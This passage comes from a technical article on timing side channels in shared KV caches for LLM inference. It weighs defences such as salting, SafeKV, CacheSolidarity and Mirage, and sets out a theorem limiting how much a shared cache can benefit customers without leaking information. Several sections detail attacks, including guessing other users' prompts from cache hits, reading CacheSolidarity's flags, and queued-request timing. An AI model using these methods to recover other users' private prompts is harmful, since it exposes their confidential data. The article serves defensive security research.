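Salting needs very little computation. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) describes KVGov, which derives each customer's salt from a secret key and the customer's identity, and this added 1.3 microseconds per request. The main drawback is that customers can no longer reuse each other's cache entries, and how much reuse is lost depends on what they send. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* reports reuse rates between users of 9% to 63% across three collections of prompts. Separate caches increased the time to first token by 2% to 9% for a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8% to 39% for a 70-billion-parameter model.

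An app or gateway can keep its customers from sharing cache hits even if the provider offers no salt. Pennas and colleagues did this in their experiments by starting each prompt with a token unique to the user, so no two users' prompts could match.

KVGov also proposes adding the salt later in the prompt, where a common template ends and private text begins. Customers could then share cache entries for a 2,000-token set of instructions but not for the 119 tokens after it. On one graphics processor, the whole prompt took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it. Addagada estimates that it would take 41.2 milliseconds with only the instructions cached, which would keep 93% of the time saved by caching the whole prompt. This is an extrapolation because vLLM can currently salt only from the first block.

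An attacker could still find out that somebody had used the template. This reveals little if the template is public, but Addagada points out that such templates often contain a company's confidential policies. Salting at the end of the template would leave those policies open to the same guessing attack.

### Letting a detector decide

SafeKV treats every new block as private and checks in the background whether other customers may reuse it. Fixed patterns catch private details such as phone numbers. A one-billion-parameter language model checks for less obvious ones and passes uncertain cases to the main model, which also uses the recent conversation. These checks delay sharing but not the response.

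The small model was about 97% accurate on ordinary prompts, but only about 50% accurate on longer prompts where the context mattered. DeepSeek-R1, acting as the main model, was more than 90% accurate on these longer prompts, but it never receives the ones that the small model confidently misclassifies as harmless.

In more than 94% of the periods tested, an attacker targeting SafeKV could not reliably tell cache hits from misses. With DeepSeek-R1 and long conversations, separate caches increased the time to first token by 118% compared with full sharing, and SafeKV increased it by 34%.

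SafeKV also stops sharing a block if its pattern of use looks suspicious. It divides the number of users who hit the block by the number of hits, so 40 hits from two accounts give 0.05. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* gives a high ratio as the trigger in one place and a low ratio in another. In either case, SafeKV reacts only after a hit, and one hit is enough for an attacker to learn that a particular text is in the cache.

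Pennas and colleagues built their own version of SafeKV because its code was not public. It protected 97% of the prompts that contained personal details. It missed, for example, "I work in the only bakery in the city", which identifies a person without naming anyone. The small model took 1.8 seconds per prompt, compared with about 0.12 seconds in SafeKV's own tests, partly because this version had the model write out a structured answer.

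### Flagging text that customers share

CacheSolidarity, the system that Pennas and colleagues propose, does not look at what a prompt means. It records who first sent each block and flags the point up to which another customer has reused it. Suppose a cache uses four-token blocks and every word is one token:

1. Alice sends "Please write a letter to Dr Novak about my epilepsy and driving", which fills three blocks.
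2. Bob sends the same text with "asthma" in place of "epilepsy". He reuses the first two blocks, and the system flags the second.
3. Carol guesses Alice's exact prompt. The third block belongs to Alice, so Carol's reuse stops at the flag, and her correct guess takes as long as a wrong one.

Alice and Bob can each still reuse their own text. CacheSolidarity achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency than separate caches, while adding 0.007 milliseconds of work per request.

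If Bob had guessed "epilepsy" on his first try, he would have hit Alice's third block before there was any flag. Pennas and colleagues acknowledge this gap and a similar one for secrets in the first block. In their four datasets, a language model guessed the private detail on its first try in 1.5% to 5% of prompts. Counting both gaps, they report that CacheSolidarity protects 96% of prompts. That figure applies to an attacker who has to guess the detail. An attacker who already suspects a specific text needs only one try, and Sun and Xiao detected such a first hit with an advantage of 0.98.

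They also found that the flags leak information. For example, an attacker could store a suspected text followed by a long passage of their own. If the victim later sends the suspected text, the system flags the end of it. When the attacker's second account requests the text and the passage together, reuse stops at the flag and the server recomputes the passage. A slow response therefore shows that the victim sent the text. Sun and Xiao read the flags with an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98. With CacheSolidarity switched off, the same measurements gave at most 0.1, so the defence created this channel.

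Before that test, they had to fix a bug in the public code that left old flags on memory the server had reused for other text. These stale flags blocked unrelated cache hits at random, which reduced the benefit of sharing without protecting anyone.

CacheSolidarity can also switch its protection off when a busy server makes hits and misses take a similar amount of time. This is risky because the queued-request attack still works under those conditions. The public code lacked this feature, so Sun and Xiao tested CacheSolidarity with its protection always on.

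### Making a hit look like a miss

Mirage lets customers share the whole cache but delays some responses. It counts how many different continuations each user tries after a sensitive opening. The first continuation gets a response at full speed, and a second one soon afterwards starts the delays. The delays end once the user has tried no new continuation for about 138 seconds.

While the delays are on, the gateway holds the first token until a target time, by which about 97% of recent cache misses had produced theirs. It then delays the rest of the response by the same amount. If the first token of a hit is ready after 150 milliseconds and the target is 418 milliseconds, every token leaves 268 milliseconds late. Delaying only the first token would release the following tokens in a burst, which would reveal the delay.

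*Mirage* reports tests of three published attacks on three models. The most successful attack recovered 92% of its targets without a defence, while none recovered more than 0.4% with Mirage. The graphics processor works on other requests while the gateway holds a response, so the server handled about 1.6 times as many requests as it did with separate caches. A classifier trained to tell delayed hits from misses had an AUC of 0.53 (guessing gives 0.5) when it used only the first token's timing, and 0.53 to 0.63 in tests that used more of the response.

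These attacks had to find a secret among hundreds or thousands of candidates. Mirage slows such a search, but an attacker checking only one text gets an undelayed response on the first attempt. A stricter setting delays that attempt too, but then an honest user's first sensitive request takes 417 milliseconds instead of 150. Mirage also counts attempts separately for each signed-in user, so someone with ten accounts could probably make ten undelayed attempts.

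Sun and Xiao tested an idealised form of Mirage's approach rather than Mirage itself. In their version, the response to a hit looks exactly like the response to a miss, but the server schedules its work as usual. They could still detect the hit with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99, because requests queued behind it finished sooner. Mirage counts the freed processor time as a benefit, but that time lets the queued requests finish sooner. The same attack should therefore also work on Mirage, although neither paper tries it.

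Delaying the queued requests too might not help. Sun and Xiao prove that a minimum release time still leaks information if a response can become ready after it. On a busy server, a request can easily wait in the queue longer than Mirage's target.

### Random delays

In one of KVGov's simulations, a random delay with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds reduced the success rate of a simplified version of Wu and colleagues' PromptPeek attack from 100% to less than 1%. The simulation assumed that a cache hit took 5 milliseconds and a miss took 50, and that the attacker looked only at the responses to its guesses.

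Sun and Xiao added delays of this size to their recorded response times. For hits of 1,024 tokens or more, their attack on an otherwise idle server still had an advantage of about 0.99. The attacker can cancel out the noise by combining the responses to many queued requests.

They also calculated how large the delays would have to be. Suppose every response gets an independent delay from an exponential distribution with mean μ. The attacker puts k requests in the processing step before the test request and k in the step after it, and a cache hit brings the second group forward by s. By comparing the earliest response in each group, the attacker gets an advantage of at least

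1 − e^(−ks/(2μ)).

With eight requests in each group, keeping this below 0.1 requires a mean delay of about 38 times s. In the experiments, the attacker instead averaged the response times of the requests behind the hit. Mean delays of 9 to 16 times s, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, then reduced the advantage to 0.1. For a typical 1,024-token hit, s is 69 milliseconds, so hiding it would delay each response by an average of roughly 0.6 to 1.1 seconds, far more time than the cache saves.

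### Why a benefit is also a signal

No choice of delays can avoid this problem entirely. A customer benefits from a shared cache only if another customer's text makes something they receive faster or cheaper, and any customer might be an attacker who measures that difference.

Sun and Xiao turn this into a limit on the benefit. Let ε be the permitted leakage, meaning the largest advantage that any group of accounts within the provider's rate limits may have in detecting whether another account sent a particular text. Now take a text x that k other accounts send or hold, and replace it in their requests with new text that nobody shares. The theorem says that this changes what a customer sees by at most kε, measured as total variation distance. If the value of what the customer sees always lies in a range of width R, then

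average gain from the k accounts' copies of x ≤ R·k·ε.

Both k and ε are unitless, so the gain has the same unit as R, such as seconds or dollars. A second version covers all shared texts at once. If replacing every text that one account shares with others gives an attacker an advantage of at most ε, then a customer's total gain from V such accounts is at most R·V·ε.

The proof replaces one account's text at a time. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have all sent x, and Dan might benefit from it. Replacing Alice's copy changes the probabilities of what Dan sees by at most ε, since otherwise Dan could detect that Alice had sent x. The same limit applies to replacing Bob's copy and then Carol's. After all three replacements, the probabilities have changed by at most 3ε, and nobody else's text can speed up Dan's request. Such a change can shift an average by at most 3ε times the width of its range.

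Suppose we count any time to first token above one second as one second, so R is 1 second. If five other accounts have sent a text and ε is 0.01, a customer can gain at most 1 × 5 × 0.01 seconds, or 50 milliseconds, on average. A 1,024-token hit normally saves 68 milliseconds, so the provider cannot pass on the full saving every time. With one other account, the limit is 10 milliseconds. If ε is 0, the limit is zero no matter how many accounts have sent the text.

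If shared cache hits leak nothing, only the provider keeps the savings. It could still use them to lower the price for everyone, as long as it set that price in advance and independently of which texts were in the cache.

The limit is much weaker for popular text. If 1,000 other accounts send the same instructions, even an ε of 0.0001 allows a gain of up to 0.1 seconds, more than the hit saves. The theorem does not show how to achieve this gain safely. One proposal is to share a text only after a secret, random number of accounts have sent it, but an attacker with enough accounts can trigger sharing by sending the text themselves. Sun and Xiao point out that if the attacker also knows when the victim sends a request, the queue will reveal whether that request hits the cache.

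They therefore recommend a separate salt for each group of users that does not trust the others. The provider may know only the account, so the gateway or app that knows the individual users should supply the salt.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem makes no assumption about how the provider identifies or separates its customers. It does have several other premises:

- The customer who benefits stays within the rate limits. Whether a provider could give heavier users a benefit and hide it from everyone else remains an open question.
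- The other accounts' responses have fixed lengths, and what those responses say does not affect the accounts' later traffic.
- The time a processing step takes does not depend on the content of the texts in it.

Mixture-of-experts models break the last premise, because a text's content determines which experts run, so Sun and Xiao exclude these models from their theorems.

The argument based on replacing one account's text at a time does not seem to rely on this premise, so a similar limit on the benefit may hold for mixture-of-experts models. But a method for hiding hits completely works only if the premise holds, because disguising the cache would not hide differences in the experts' work.

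### Hiding hits exactly

Sun and Xiao also describe a method with zero leakage. The provider simulates a second copy of the scheduler that treats every hit on another customer's text as a miss. The real server skips the cached work but holds each response, error message and bill until the time set by the simulation. Customers see what they would see with separate caches, and the skipped work leaves the provider's processors idle, which saves energy.

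The proof covers only a single server that releases responses at exactly the right time and uses batch-invariant kernels, which keep the text of a response from depending on other requests. Every real step also has to finish before the simulated one ends, so the provider has to know in advance how long a step can take.

A timing test ran a model's matrix multiplications in steps with fixed deadlines. When the deadlines left no spare time, an attacker could detect a skipped step with an advantage of 0.98, because the processor ran faster after a rest and missed fewer deadlines. Adding 2% to each deadline lowered the advantage to 0.55, and adding 5% hid the signal in one run. In a repeat with a different calibration, the signal disappeared at 4% but remained at 3%, 5% and 7%, with an advantage of 0.19 to 0.57.

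The extra waiting can also cancel out the time the cache saves. Suppose a full step takes about 156 milliseconds and the provider can predict its length to within 0.77%, or 1.2 milliseconds. On a server that is continuously processing prompts, every step that might contain a hit has to be 1.2 milliseconds longer, whether or not there is one. After about 57 such steps, or nine seconds, the added waiting equals the time saved by one 1,024-token hit. Sun and Xiao prove that a provider with imperfect predictions cannot avoid this kind of lost time just by pausing work and holding back responses.

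### Predictive mitigation

Predictive mitigation, an older defence against timing channels, predicts when each response will be ready and releases it at that time. If a response is late, the system allows more time in later predictions. The schedule depends only on public information and past mistakes, so an attacker learns something only when a prediction is wrong. For a single test of the cache, the attacker's advantage is at most the probability of a wrong prediction when the text is cached plus the probability of a wrong prediction when it is not.

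Sun and Xiao applied this to their recorded response times, using a predictor that knew how the attack worked. On an idle server, the method kept the attacker's advantage below 0.1 for texts of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, but delayed responses by 10 to 12 milliseconds compared with separate caches. With other customers' traffic, it kept the advantage that low in only two of eight tests, and the delay was more than half a second. Customers would have been better off with a salt, which keeps their caches separate.

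*Isonomy* (2026) adapts predictive mitigation to services with several servers, where a router may send a request to the server that already holds its text. It calculates release times by replaying the scheduler and can work alongside defences that limit what customers share. It also points out that earlier defences were each tested on a single server.

### Other optimisations

Constant-time programming also hides a secret by giving up optimizations that make running time depend on it. The owner of an RSA key and the attacker are normally different people, so the owner could safely use faster code on a computer whose timing nobody else can observe. A provider with a shared cache cannot keep timing from attackers this way, because it cannot tell which customers are attackers, and the speed-up it gives honest customers is also what attackers measure.

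A semantic cache is the closest parallel because its users also benefit from other people's requests. If questions close enough to share an answer count as shared text, replacing one account's questions at a time should give a similar limit. But the provider would have more to hide, because a stored answer may be worded differently from a new one.

The speed-up from speculative decoding comes from a user's own response, so the limit on gains from other accounts does not apply. Carlini and Nasr propose sending text at fixed intervals, which can hide the variation in speed and still keep part of the average gain if the pace is faster than ordinary decoding. This method cannot preserve a customer's gain from a particular shared text, because that gain exists only if somebody else has sent the text.

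Queued requests also make early exits hard to hide. If a server stops early on an easy input and immediately starts the next request, everyone waiting gets a response sooner. Delaying the easy input's response until a fixed time would hide the early exit from someone who sees only that response, but not from a customer whose request was next in the queue.
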